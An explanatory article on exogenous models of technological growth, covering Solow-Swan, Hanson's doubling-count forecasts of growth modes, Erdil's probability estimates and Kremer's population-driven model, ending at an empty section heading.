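# Exogenous Models of Technological Growth and the Timing of Accelerations

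## What it means for technology to be driven from outside

In an exogenous model of technological growth, something the model does not explain sets the pace of technical progress. Economists built the best-known example in 1956 to describe steady growth in industrial economies. Forecasters now use such models to address the harder question of when the growth of the world economy will next speed up.

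Farming and industry each brought a marked acceleration in economic growth. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) points out that world product, the world's total output adjusted for inflation, doubled between 2000 and 2019, while humanity's earliest doublings perhaps took millennia.

One possible cause of another acceleration is growth itself. The economist Robin Hanson described the history of world product as a few growth modes, long periods of roughly constant exponential growth. According to Sandberg's summary in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the next mode should begin some time in the 21st century if each lasts for about the same number of doublings. On this view, the economy approaches the next acceleration by growing, and a long slump delays it. The other possible cause is something outside the growth process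 reaching a certain point, however much the economy has grown in the meantime. The two views differ in their pacing variable, the quantity used to measure how far away the next acceleration is.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. If output starts at Y0 and grows at rate g, then after t years it is

Y(t) = Y0 · exp(g·t)

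and it doubles every ln 2 / g years, or roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in percent. At 3.5% a year, output doubles in about 20 years. It is four times its starting level after 40 years and eight times after 60. Small differences in the rate matter a great deal over such spans. Output per head in the United States has grown by 1.7% a year on average since 1820, by Roodman's figures, and at that rate a doubling takes about 41 years.

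Under exponential growth, output rises by a larger amount each year, but the growth rate and the doubling time stay constant. Although people often use "exponential" to mean "faster and faster", an acceleration here means a rise in the growth rate itself, which shortens the doubling time.

How a slowdown in growth affects a forecast depends on the pacing variable. Suppose one forecaster expects the next acceleration after three more doublings of world product. At 3.5% annual growth, that is 60 years away, and at 1.75% it is 120 years away. A second forecaster expects the acceleration when computers reach a certain price, and thinks that price falls independently of economic growth. This forecaster has no reason to change the date when growth slows.

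### Where the boundary of a model runs

A quantity is exogenous if nothing the model explains can change it, and endogenous if the model determines its value, so that growth can feed back on it. A model's external driver is the exogenous quantity that sets the pace of technological progress in the model.

Whether a quantity is external or internal depends on where the modeller draws the boundary. Population is external in Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), where the labour force grows at a constant rate whatever happens to wages. It is internal in a 1993 model by Michael Kremer, which Sandberg also summarises. In that model, income per head stays at subsistence, so population is whatever the current technology can support, and a larger population produces more inventions. Someone could use both models for different centuries without contradiction.

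A model can also be partly exogenous and partly endogenous. Roodman describes a system in which technology, capital, population and skills each have a growth equation, and distinguishes three cases. The system is purely exogenous if none of these inputs responds to any other, partially endogenous if some do, and fully endogenous if every input affects the growth of every other, directly or through other inputs. By this definition the 1956 model is partially endogenous, because its capital stock responds to output. Economists still call it an exogenous growth model because the part that determines its long-run growth rate comes from outside.

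### The Solow-Swan model

Trevor Swan, an Australian economist, independently developed essentially the same model and published it ten months after Solow (Dimand and Spencer 2008, *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model*). Solow and Swan were both responding to earlier work by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, in which steady growth required the saving rate to equal the product of the capital-output ratio and the growth rate of the labour force, neither of which depended on it. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalled two discomforts with that theory. It made steady growth a matter of luck, though history contained plenty of it. It also implied that a country with spare labour could double its growth rate just by doubling its saving rate, which sounded too easy.

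The remedy was to let firms substitute capital for labour. In the form that is now most common, output is

Y = K^α · (A·L)^(1−α)

where K is capital (machines, buildings), L is labour, and A is the technology level, which says how much output the same inputs yield. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and a third is a conventional value. Because α is below 1, capital has diminishing returns. With α at a third, doubling the machines while keeping the same workers and the same technology raises output by only 26%. Doubling them again adds another 26%, for twice as many new machines.

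Three rules then move the economy forward. The labour force grows at a constant rate n. People save a constant share s of output, and their saving becomes new capital. And technology improves by itself:

A(t) = A0 · exp(g·t)

If a country with n at 1% and g at 2% permanently doubles its saving rate from 10% to 20% of output, its capital growth jumps from 3% to 6% a year and its output growth from 3% to 4%. Each year's saving is a fixed share of output, so while capital grows faster than output, saving becomes a smaller percentage of the capital stock. Capital and output growth therefore gradually fall back to 3%. The country ends up about 41% richer than it would otherwise have been, but grows no faster than before.

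The algebra gives the same result in one line. Once capital and output are growing at the same rate, output per worker equals

Y/L = A · (s / (n + g))^(α/(1−α))

Everything in the bracket is a constant. Saving more makes the constant larger, but only A keeps growing, so in the long run output per worker grows at g whatever people save. (In the 1956 article A multiplies the whole of output and not just labour, which makes the long-run rate g/(1−α), or one and a half times g when α is a third. The article prints a lower figure through a slip in the algebra. The lesson about saving is unchanged.)

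Taking g from outside the model matters because g is large. Solow found that American output per hour of work doubled between 1909 and 1949, and that more capital per hour accounted for only about an eighth of the increase. The other seven-eighths went to "technical change", a label that covered any shift in the relation between inputs and output, as *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* notes. Edward Denison later split this remainder into parts, crediting the advance of knowledge with 64% of the growth in output per person employed from 1929 to 1982, and workers' education with 30%. These figures rest on strong assumptions about wages and prices. Solow asked readers to take them as orders of magnitude, but even so, most of the growth came from the term that the model leaves unexplained.

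### Why the growth rate went unexplained

Solow (1994) wrote in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* that no one could have meant to deny that technical progress depends partly on the economy. Firms spend money on research and presumably hope to get it back. But nobody had anything useful to say about how that spending led to progress, at least in a form that would fit into a model of the whole economy. In the 1950s, a simple formula linking the two would have looked rash.

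Economists also faced a technical obstacle. Many firms can use the same discovery at once, so doubling output takes twice the factories and workers but not a second discovery. If competitive markets pay capital and labour what they add to production, those payments use up the whole value of output and leave nothing to pay an inventor. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, observes that Solow avoided this problem by treating technology as a free public input that arrives from outside. The alternative was a model of the whole economy in which many firms have some market power and can profit from their discoveries, but economists had no convenient model of that sort until the late 1970s.

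Critics found the result unsatisfying early on. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow complained that trend projections are "basically a confession of ignorance" and that policy cannot act on them. *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, which quotes the complaint, likens Solow's technology term to Moore's law, a trend that depends only on time. The economist Moses Abramovitz called the unexplained part of growth a measure of our ignorance.

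In *The Origins of Endogenous Growth*, Romer (1994) knew of no economist who had ever seriously defended the idea that technological change is literally a function of elapsed time. The overall rate of discovery depends on what people do, although the idea is tempting because any single discovery may be random and looks like luck. Someone prospecting for gold succeeds or fails for reasons mostly beyond anyone's control, but more gold turns up when more people go prospecting. The same holds for people experimenting with bacteria.

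This seems right as a criticism of the model as an explanation, and Solow conceded much of it. But he replied that exogenous does not have to mean constant, erratic, or mysterious. The rate of progress may change for reasons that make sense in hindsight but lie outside the model. Research fields also open and close for reasons that have little to do with money, so some technical progress is probably external to the economy.

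The replacements have an awkward feature too. Romer writes the growth of technology in a general form that amounts to

dA/dt = g · A^φ

If φ equals exactly 1 and g is constant, this is the Solow-Swan assumption, and technology grows exponentially. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls towards zero. If φ is even slightly above 1, technology reaches infinity at a finite date. Models that try to explain steady growth from within need some exponent of this kind to equal exactly 1. Solow calculated the effect of a small deviation in the simplest of these models, which assume that capital has no diminishing returns. If a 1% increase in capital raised output by 1.05% instead of 1%, a difference that might be too small to detect in data, a country that invests a tenth of its output would reach infinite output in about 200 years.

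Roodman reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite case, in which every input responds to output. Steady positive growth then essentially never occurs, and it appears in models of this family only when someone assumes it. The Solow-Swan model assumes steady growth, so it cannot count as evidence that growth will stay steady. With a constant g, it will also never produce a lasting acceleration.

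### Three ways to get an acceleration from outside

The same goes for any external driver that grows steadily. Call the driver D and suppose that the technology level follows it as a power:

A = c · D^β

If D grows at a constant rate d, then A grows at the constant rate β·d. For example, if D grows by 4% a year and β is one half, technology grows by 2% a year, and therefore income per head also grows by 2% a year in the long run. The rate is the same in every century, so growth can speed up only if something about the driver or its effect changes. This can happen in three ways.

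If the driver D speeds up to 8% growth a year, technology growth rises to 4%. The model doesn't explain why the driver sped up, so a forecast needs a separate theory of the driver. The result also depends on where the driver enters the model. In a model by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the amount of computing sets the growth *rate* of knowledge rather than its level, so a steady exponential rise in computing makes knowledge grow faster and faster. Sandberg asks why computing should come from outside this model, when more knowledge would presumably help people build more of it. With any such feedback, the solution to the equations reaches infinity at a finite date.

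A steady driver can also change the economy's growth rate by making some technology cheap or good enough to adopt, which is known as a threshold crossing. If a machine costs a hundred times as much as the labour it could replace, and its price halves every three years, it will become cheaper than that labour after about 20 years. Adopting it then suddenly becomes worthwhile, even though the price trend hasn't changed. Growth figures from before the crossing would be little help in predicting it, so a forecaster would have to watch the price.

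Finally, a one-off change outside the economy can remove a limit on growth. Swan's version of the model, which includes a fixed supply of land, shows how. If capital, labour and land have equal weight in production, and population and the technology level each grow by 1% a year, crowding on the land cancels the whole benefit of better technology, and income per head does not grow. If a new resource then frees production from land, and land's weight in production passes to labour, long-run growth in income per head rises from zero to 1% a year, although technology is improving no faster than before. A windfall that merely adds to output would, like a higher saving rate, raise the level of income but not its long-run growth rate.

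Researchers have proposed several outside drivers of technological growth. The simplest is calendar time, as in the general form of Moore's law, the hypothesis that a technology's cost falls exponentially over time. Another is population, on the grounds that more people have more ideas. The usual candidate for the start of farming is a change in climate, and for industry it is a new source of energy. For artificial intelligence, it is compute, the amount of calculation used to train, run or experiment with AI systems. The competing approach uses the doubling count, the number of times world product has doubled within a growth mode, and needs no outside driver.

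## Forecasting by counting doublings of the world economy

Hanson (1998) developed the doubling-count approach in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He fitted a few exponential curves to two million years of world product, then used the doubling counts from the fit to estimate when the next growth mode would begin. He revised the paper several times, which changed some of the numbers. The numbers below come from the 3 May 2000 revision unless another version is named.

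### The data

Nobody measured world product before modern times, so a long series has to be reconstructed. The economic historian Brad De Long built one from population estimates. Population growth and income per head move together when people live close to subsistence, so De Long inferred income from population growth using a simple linear relation. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* calls the income estimates crude but finds the series plausible.

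Hanson kept De Long's figures from 10,000 BC onwards. He replaced the earlier ones, which were based on a single source from 1960, with two newer population estimates, about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 data points and measures output by the number of people it could support at subsistence.

Those two estimates strongly influence the fitted growth rate for the foraging era. Going from 10,000 people to half a million takes 5.6 doublings, and the dates are 1.25 million years apart, so population doubles about once every 220,000 years. This is almost exactly the fitted rate for the whole era.

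### Fitting the modes

The simpler of the two models is a sum of exponentials:

Y(t) = c1·2^(t/T1) + c2·2^(t/T2) + c3·2^(t/T3) + c4·2^(t/T4)

Each term has a starting size c and a doubling time T. At first, a slow-growing term with a large starting size makes up nearly all of the total. A fast-growing term starts very small, adds little to the total for a very long time, and eventually overtakes the slow one. With four terms, and so eight adjustable parameters, Hanson got an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, had an error of 10% but has far fewer parameters.

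One of the four terms is awkward. It doubles every 58 years, leads only from 1730 to 1903, and matches no obvious era. Hanson suspected that it was there just to smooth the passage from farming to industry, which a plain sum makes too abrupt. So the second model drops it and joins the remaining terms with a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

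Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a sets how sharply one gives way to the other. At a = 1 the formula is the sum of x and y. For very large a it is the larger of x and y, so the switch is instant. As a falls towards zero, the switch slows without limit. This model also has eight adjustable numbers, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller.

| Fit | Mode | Doubling time | Largest from | Doublings of world product |
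|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.7 |
| Sum | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 7.5 |
| Sum | (unnamed) | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 |
| Sum | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | more than 6.3 |
| CES | Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| CES | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| CES | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

In the CES version, which Hanson preferred, farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. For comparison, Hanson added an older trend in brain size rather than output. The largest animal brain doubled in size about every 34 million years over the last 550 million years, or about 16 times.

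The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson interprets this to mean that farming replaced foraging because the two competed for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other. Under the CES formula, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates. With a at 0.094, the growth rate takes about 430 years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way between the farming and industrial rates, which is a remarkably slow change.

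This is also why the table has industry taking the lead only in 2020. That date puzzled the programmer Hal Finney (2000), who commented on a draft on a mailing list. He thought factories surely already produced more than farms, and he asked how industry could double every 6.3 years when it had never grown that fast. Hanson (2000) replied to the second point that growth halfway through the transition runs at only half its eventual rate, so the observed doubling time of about 15 years was consistent with the model. On the first point, the paper uses "industry" loosely. It looks for things that were already growing at the new rate while the old mode still dominated, and finds scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. The new mode may therefore be closer to organised science than to manufacturing.

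### From a curve to a count

The only variable in either formula is t, the date. Neither formula includes the number of times the economy has doubled. Roodman points out that, read literally, the equations imply that the growth that led to every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, and that each kind of growth merely needed a different amount of time to become visible.

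This is hard to believe as history. The industrial term doubles every 15 years, so extrapolating it back from 1903 to the birth of Christ halves it about 127 times. World product in 1903 was worth the subsistence of some billions of people, so the industrial economy of the early Roman Empire would have been worth far less than a billionth of a billionth of one person's subsistence.

The sum of exponentials also gives the wrong answer if transitions depend on the number of doublings, because the fitted curve is driven by calendar time. Suppose a plague had permanently halved the farming economy before 1730. The terms in the sum do not affect one another, so the next term would have overtaken the smaller farming term about 60 years earlier. A doubling count implies a later transition, because the economy would have had to make up the loss.

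The reason for counting doublings comes from a separate idea about causes. Hanson suggests that faster growth did not start earlier because a new growth mode may be impossible in an economy below a certain size, density or level of technology. For instance, farming villages need enough people nearby, and specialised trades need enough customers. On this account, a slump delays the next mode.

Hanson also offers a version in which luck affects the timing, and the number of chances to discover a new mode is proportional to the size of the economy. The timing is still fairly predictable when measured in doublings. If world product doubles at a steady pace, each doubling brings about as many chances as all the mode's earlier doublings combined, so the probability of a transition rises quickly from near zero to near certainty. On that assumption, the middle 80% of possible transition dates span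 about four and a half doublings.

Minimum scale explains why a threshold would exist, but not where it lies. Industry became possible when the economy was a few hundred times larger than when farming did, but that is no reason to expect the next threshold to be a few hundred times larger again. The regular spacing is an extra assumption that has to come from the historical counts. Hanson's list of possible thresholds also includes the price of some key technology. If that price falls for reasons unrelated to world product, the trigger is an outside trend, and counting doublings will mislead.

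### Dates for the next mode

To get a forecast, Hanson assumed that each mode's doubling count is a fresh draw from one unchanging distribution, and likewise each jump in the growth rate. Every past value is then a sample of what the next might be. Applying each past count to the current mode gives a set of sample dates for its end:

| Fit and method of counting | If industry lasts as long as an earlier mode of world product | If it lasts as long as the brain-size trend |
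|---|---|---|
| Sum, growth credited to the mode | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, growth credited to the mode | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, growth since the mode took the lead | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

"Growth credited to the mode" compares world product at the end of a mode with what it would have been had that mode never existed. Because industry emerged gradually, the CES fit credits it with more than nine doublings by 2000, twenty years before industry was due to become the dominant mode. That is more than the fit credits to foraging or farming, which is why both sample dates in the middle row had passed before Hanson wrote.

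The bottom row counts a mode's doublings only from when that mode becomes the largest, so industry's count starts from zero in 2020. At 6.3 years per doubling, farming's 7.6 doublings take about 48 years and foraging's 8.9 take 56, which gives the dates shown. The same data and fitted curve therefore give dates 80 to 90 years apart, depending on how doublings are counted, and no evidence settles that choice.

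If the next jump resembles past ones, the CES fit gives a doubling time for the world economy of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, while the sum of exponentials allows anything from about 18 days to four years. Hanson's confidence also varied between versions. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), which announced the first results in June 1998, forecast that the next growth mode would arrive within about 50 years, with output doubling in anywhere from a month to four years. In May 2000, Hanson wrote that it was "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change would come within a century. The abstract of the next version, that December, gave a doubling time in days but said that the record "weakly suggests" it, a level of confidence that seems better justified.

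Hanson ran one check on the method by refitting both models to data ending in 1900. The sum of exponentials then predicted that world product would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold increase. The CES model predicted only a 22-fold increase, mainly because it put the transition to industry around 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the eventual doubling time hardly changed (6.4 years against 6.3), and Hanson concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

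But this tests only the fitted curve, not the method of counting doublings. Industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so the models only had to extend a growth mode already present in the data. A fairer test is to forecast the end of farming using foraging as the only precedent, as someone in the farming era would have had to do. In the sum of exponentials, foraging lasted 8.7 doublings and farming doubled output every 860 years. If farming had lasted as many doublings as foraging, it would have continued for about 7,500 years, until around AD 2780, but in the fit it gave way to industry in 1730.

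That forecast is off by a thousand years, but by only 1.2 doublings. If doublings are the right unit, an error of that size would now amount to about 24 years. This is a fair defense of the method, but it rests on one approximate success, which depends heavily on the foraging figure.

### Putting probabilities on the count

Ege Erdil's essay *Phase transitions and AGI* (2022), written for a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, turned the counts into a probability distribution, which a list of sample dates does not provide. Erdil calls modes "phases", and asks how soon the industrial phase will end and whether artificial intelligence will end it.

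Erdil's preferred version treats the number of doublings in a phase as a draw from an exponential distribution. This means that a phase is equally likely to end in any doubling, however many it has already had. If λ is the rate of ending, the chance that a phase lasts more than d doublings is

P(D > d) = exp(−λ·d)

Nobody knows λ, so the calculation averages over the possible values, giving most weight to those that fit the record:

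1. Before any data, λ gets a weight proportional to 1/λ, a standard choice for someone who knows nothing about its scale.
2. Two phases have ended, after 8.9 and 7.5 doublings. (Erdil cites Hanson for both. In the May 2000 tables, one number is in the CES fit and the other in the sum of exponentials.) This multiplies the weight by λ²·exp(−16.4·λ).
3. The industrial phase has gone through about 10 doublings without ending, which multiplies the weight by exp(−10·λ).

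The weight on each λ is now proportional to λ·exp(−26.4·λ). Averaging the survival probability over these weights gives

P(more than d further doublings) = (26.4 / (26.4 + d))²

Erdil found the answer by simulation, but it can be calculated exactly with a formula. World product doubles roughly every 20 years. The chance that the phase ends within two more doublings, or about 40 years, is 14%, and the chance that it ends within five is 29%. The median is about 11 doublings, or 220 years, away.

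Those conversions into years assume that growth continues at today's rate. Roodman says a conventional forecast has world growth settling at 2.5% a year or less. At 2.5%, 11 doublings would take about 300 years. Doubling times also may not be constant, even within a mode. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts over time, not by equal percentages. If output behaved the same way, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, and a count of 11 doublings would be nearly useless as a forecast.

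Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, under which very long phases are much more common. To handle short phases, this version models D + 1 instead of D, but the other steps are the same. The chance of a transition within two doublings falls to about 5%, and the median rises to about 175 further doublings, or 3,500 years at the current pace. By then, world product would have grown by a factor of more than 10^52. Erdil rejected this version on similar grounds, because doublings are already a logarithmic measure, so a heavy tail in doublings puts a lot of probability on economies that physics may not allow. The argument is good, but it means that the choice between a median of 11 and a median of 175 depends on a judgement about physical limits and not on the two past transitions.

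The essay's argument about AI uses a quicker estimate. Ten doublings have passed without the phase ending, which suggests a chance of about 10% per doubling and a median near 7 further doublings. Erdil described the constant-rate assumption as rather optimistic. Two endings in 26.4 doublings would give a rate of 7.6% and a median of 9, and allowing for uncertainty in the rate raises the median back to 11.

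Erdil then asks how much evidence would be needed to expect a transition soon. A 14% chance within two doublings means odds of about 6 to 1 against it. To reach even odds, the evidence would have to be about six times as likely if a transition is that close as if it is not. Erdil thought that AI developments up to 2022 fell far short of this, while giving a 65% chance that AI would be the cause if a transition came in the next hundred years or so. The calculation does not include evidence from AI, so someone who thinks that evidence is more than six times as likely under an early transition can accept every step and still expect one.

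An exponential distribution is an odd choice here, however. The doubling count was interesting because the past counts were so similar, and under an exponential distribution that similarity is luck. Two draws from such a distribution would be as close together as 7.5 and 8.9 only about one time in twelve. Someone who takes the closeness seriously should use a distribution concentrated around eight doublings, and would then have to say that the next transition is overdue.

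### What two transitions can support

Two completed modes provide little evidence about whether the typical mode is short or very long. In Erdil's exponential version, the average length of a mode could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 doublings to more than 70. The growth of animal brains can be added as a third case, but it isn't a measure of output, and its length of 16 doublings weakens the pattern.

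One of the two cases is also barely data. The draft that Finney quoted in March 2000 still used the old population estimates, and the mode before farming had 4.7 doublings in one fit and 5.3 in the other. Two months later, with two new population figures, it had 8.7 and 8.9. Using the draft's numbers, the exercise of predicting the end of farming from foraging gives a date around 700 BC instead of AD 2780. The similarity between the counts, which is the whole basis for expecting a third like them, appeared when the data changed. (Erdil's formula copes better than Hanson's sample dates do. Putting in 5.3 and 7.6 moves its median only from 11 doublings to 9.5.)

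Genetic evidence gives further reason to doubt that foragers multiplied steadily for two million years. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* fits the variation in human DNA with a model in which the population fell tenfold about a million years ago. *Autosomal Resequence Data Reveal Late Stone Age Signals of Population Expansion* finds that genetic data from African foragers and farmers best match exponential growth that began only within the last 50,000 years. Both estimates are of the effective population, roughly the number of people who pass on genes, which can differ considerably from the total population. Still, neither the fall nor the late rise is what we would expect if the population had doubled steadily every 224,000 years.

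Hanson later tested the foraging mode against archaeological evidence. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that the model implies a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago. New finds seemed to fit this: stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages. These finds are some evidence for the model, since many people had believed in the revolution, but they would also fit any other theory of gradual acceleration, including the hyperbolic one.

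Even if the counts were accurate, they might come from unrelated events. In *Non-causal models*, Armstrong (2012) asks how the forecast would have changed if history had gone a little differently. Farming might have started much later if there had been fewer plants worth growing, and industry might have started much earlier if Greek inventors had been luckier. Either change would alter the intervals and growth rates used in Hanson's model, and therefore its forecast. Yet it is hard to see why the number of easily domesticated species in prehistory should affect how hard it is to build a thinking machine. Armstrong's examples need some care because several are changes to dates, and someone who thinks accelerations require a minimum economic scale could reply that the Greek economy was too small for its inventions to matter. The point about crops is harder to answer this way.

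In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel makes the related argument that growth may have had different causes in each era. Human evolution may have driven most growth in the foraging era. Farming economies grew by clearing land, spreading better crops and animals, and accumulating capital such as draught animals. Industrial economies have fossil fuels and deliberate research. If the causes differ this much, the number of doublings in one era is little help in predicting the number in the next. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, likewise sees no very strong reason for the timing of growth modes to follow any pattern, but accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if it does.

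Readers of Erdil's essay raised the same worry. One objected that calling two transitions "phase shifts" makes them sound like instances of a law. Erdil agreed that the essay alone did not justify the term, but said that a more detailed look at history did. He acknowledged that the evidence was scant, but argued that a forecast needs some model. Assuming that the present growth rate will last forever is also a model, he said, and it has a worse record over thousands of years.

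Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned whether there had been distinct phases at all. He had tried fitting mixtures of exponentials and found that they gave quite different parameters for each population and poor forecasts a century ahead. A model with eight free parameters can fit a lot of noise. The strongest counterexample was Britain, where output grew by about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, and by about 2% a year from then until the early twentieth century. The earlier rate doubles output in about 115 years, far faster than the 900 years of the farming phase, so it is unclear which phase Britain was in.

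Erdil had placed the start of the transition in the first half of the seventeenth century, partly because British income per head seemed to break from its trend around the Civil War. After seeing these figures, Erdil conceded that total output shows no such break, that the evidence favoured a smoother account, and that the picture was less clear than it had seemed. Nor did Erdil defend Hanson's formulas. Countries industrialised at different times, and a simple curve for the whole world blends these transitions together, which would explain why the CES fit has industry taking over as late as 2020.

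Erdil and Christiano still disagreed about how to judge the models. Erdil wanted to score them on the probability they assigned, given how long the last doubling of world product took, to output growing more than eightfold in the next period of the same length. Christiano replied that this had happened at most once in the record, so the score would depend mostly on how one set the model up. Erdil counted two such cases. By the end, Erdil accepted that a hyperbolic model might fit the data better overall and that it was reasonable to prefer one, but still would not trust it to forecast a sudden transition.

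Roodman, who built a hyperbolic model, partly agrees with Erdil. When fitted to data up to 1700, the model gave only about a 10% chance of output as high as the world actually had in 1820. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman granted that accelerations may well come in episodes. But nobody had written down simple equations in which the state of the economy produces such episodes by itself. Minimum scale is the beginning of such a theory, but until someone can explain what sets the thresholds, the doubling count is only a pattern in two cases with a plausible explanation.

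## Population as the driver

Population offers a mechanism for technological growth, which the doubling count lacks. People make discoveries that everyone can use, so a larger population should make more of them. If higher output in turn raises the population, growth keeps accelerating. If something outside the model sets population growth, technology settles into a steady rate of growth, which fades when population stops rising.

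### More people, more ideas, more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of the first case from three assumptions. Output depends on the technology level A, the population P and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A · P^(1−γ)

Here γ is land's weight in production, perhaps a third in a farming economy. Income per head is A/P^γ, which falls as people crowd onto the land. The second assumption is that population rises or falls until income per head is at subsistence, y*, which gives

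P^γ = A / y*

Finally, each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. If q is research productivity per person, then

growth rate of A = q · P

By the second equation, population grows 1/γ times as fast as technology. (When γ is a third, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.) So

growth rate of P = (q/γ) · P = k · P

The growth rate is proportional to the population itself. This is hyperbolic growth, and its solution is

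P(t) = 1 / (k · (T − t))

where T is the date at which population becomes infinite. Population doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. With 64 years to go, the next doubling takes 32 years, the one after it 16, then 8, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 64 years.

If Solow's assumption replaces the third one, technology grows at a constant rate g set outside the model. Population then grows at the constant rate g/γ, regardless of its size. Kremer compared the two predictions using estimates of world population from 1 million BC to 1990. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until AD 1, by 0.073% until 1600, and by 2% in the 1960s. Across the whole series, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

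The evidence rules out a constant outside rate of technological growth, but not one that rises over time. Kremer found that the calendar year explained almost none of the variation in growth, but that a suitably chosen exponential function of the year could explain it as well as population did. The two explanations are hard to separate because population has mostly risen over time and there is only one world history to test them on.

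### Regions cut off from one another

To separate the effect of population from the effect of time, Kremer compared regions that had had equally long to develop but had different numbers of people. Rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another when the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC. If technology improves by itself, a region's size should not have affected how advanced it was when contact resumed around 1500, but if people drive technology, the larger regions, which presumably started with more people, should have been ahead.

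| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Density the model gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers. If size made no difference, four regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24. Flinders Island, a much smaller island near Tasmania, also fits the pattern, because its last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

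The regional comparison is better evidence against exogenous timing than the world time series, though the four regions differ in many ways besides population. For example, larger landmasses tend to have more plants and animals worth domesticating. The model also fits the regions' population densities less well than their ranking. It predicts about a sixth of the actual density for the Americas, and it matches the Old World only if the population effect is more than six times as strong as in the world time series.

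*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* later tested the idea by comparing islands as they were around the time of early European contact, and found simpler tools where there were fewer people. Two earlier studies of continental peoples had found no such link, but they had no data on how much contact each group had with its neighbours.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

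If we start Kremer's curve from the 3.02 billion people alive in 1960, population becomes infinite in about 2023. Three members of an electrical engineering department in Illinois had published nearly the same date in 1960, without any economic model. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, reasoned that most animals compete as they become more crowded, but humans communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at protecting itself from nature. They fitted 24 population estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

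N(t) = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical error of 7%. The decimal part of 2026.87 corresponds to Friday 13 November, which was also von Foerster's 115th birthday, as Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out. The exact day was a joke, since the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way. The forecast was also conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years.

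The formula gives about 47 billion people for the start of 2023, but *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) puts the actual population that year at 8.06 billion.

When the trend broke depends on what one measures. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who dates the peak in the growth rate to the early 1960s, and the historian Alan MacEachern, who says that population fell behind the curve only from about 1993. Both can be right. The formula implies average growth of 1.6% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s, while the actual rates in Kremer's data were 2.0%, 1.9% and 1.8%. Population was already above the curve in 1960 and grew faster than the curve for another decade, so the forecast still looked accurate in the 1980s, after growth had stopped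 accelerating, and population did not fall below the curve until the 1990s.

With data ending in 1990, Kremer could not establish statistically whether there was a break in 1970. He found little evidence of one when he gave less weight to short periods, but did find one when he weighted all periods equally. Still, he thought this slowdown in population growth differed from earlier ones because it came from people having fewer children as they grew richer, rather than from plagues, wars and invasions.

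In the full version of the model, population takes time to catch up with technology, so income rises above subsistence when technology improves quickly enough. Population growth then slows if people with high incomes choose smaller families. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung, says much of the earlier acceleration came from falling child mortality, which cannot keep falling once few children die. Ediev still thinks the 1960 curve may have captured a real feedback between population and knowledge, but one that could not last indefinitely.

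In the same article, the economist Javier Birchenall warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that population decline will continue indefinitely. Deaths in Japan now exceed births by enough to shrink the population by 0.77% a year. If the whole world's population kept shrinking at that rate, people would eventually die out, but birth rates can change now, as they could in 1960.

### Adding chance to the curve

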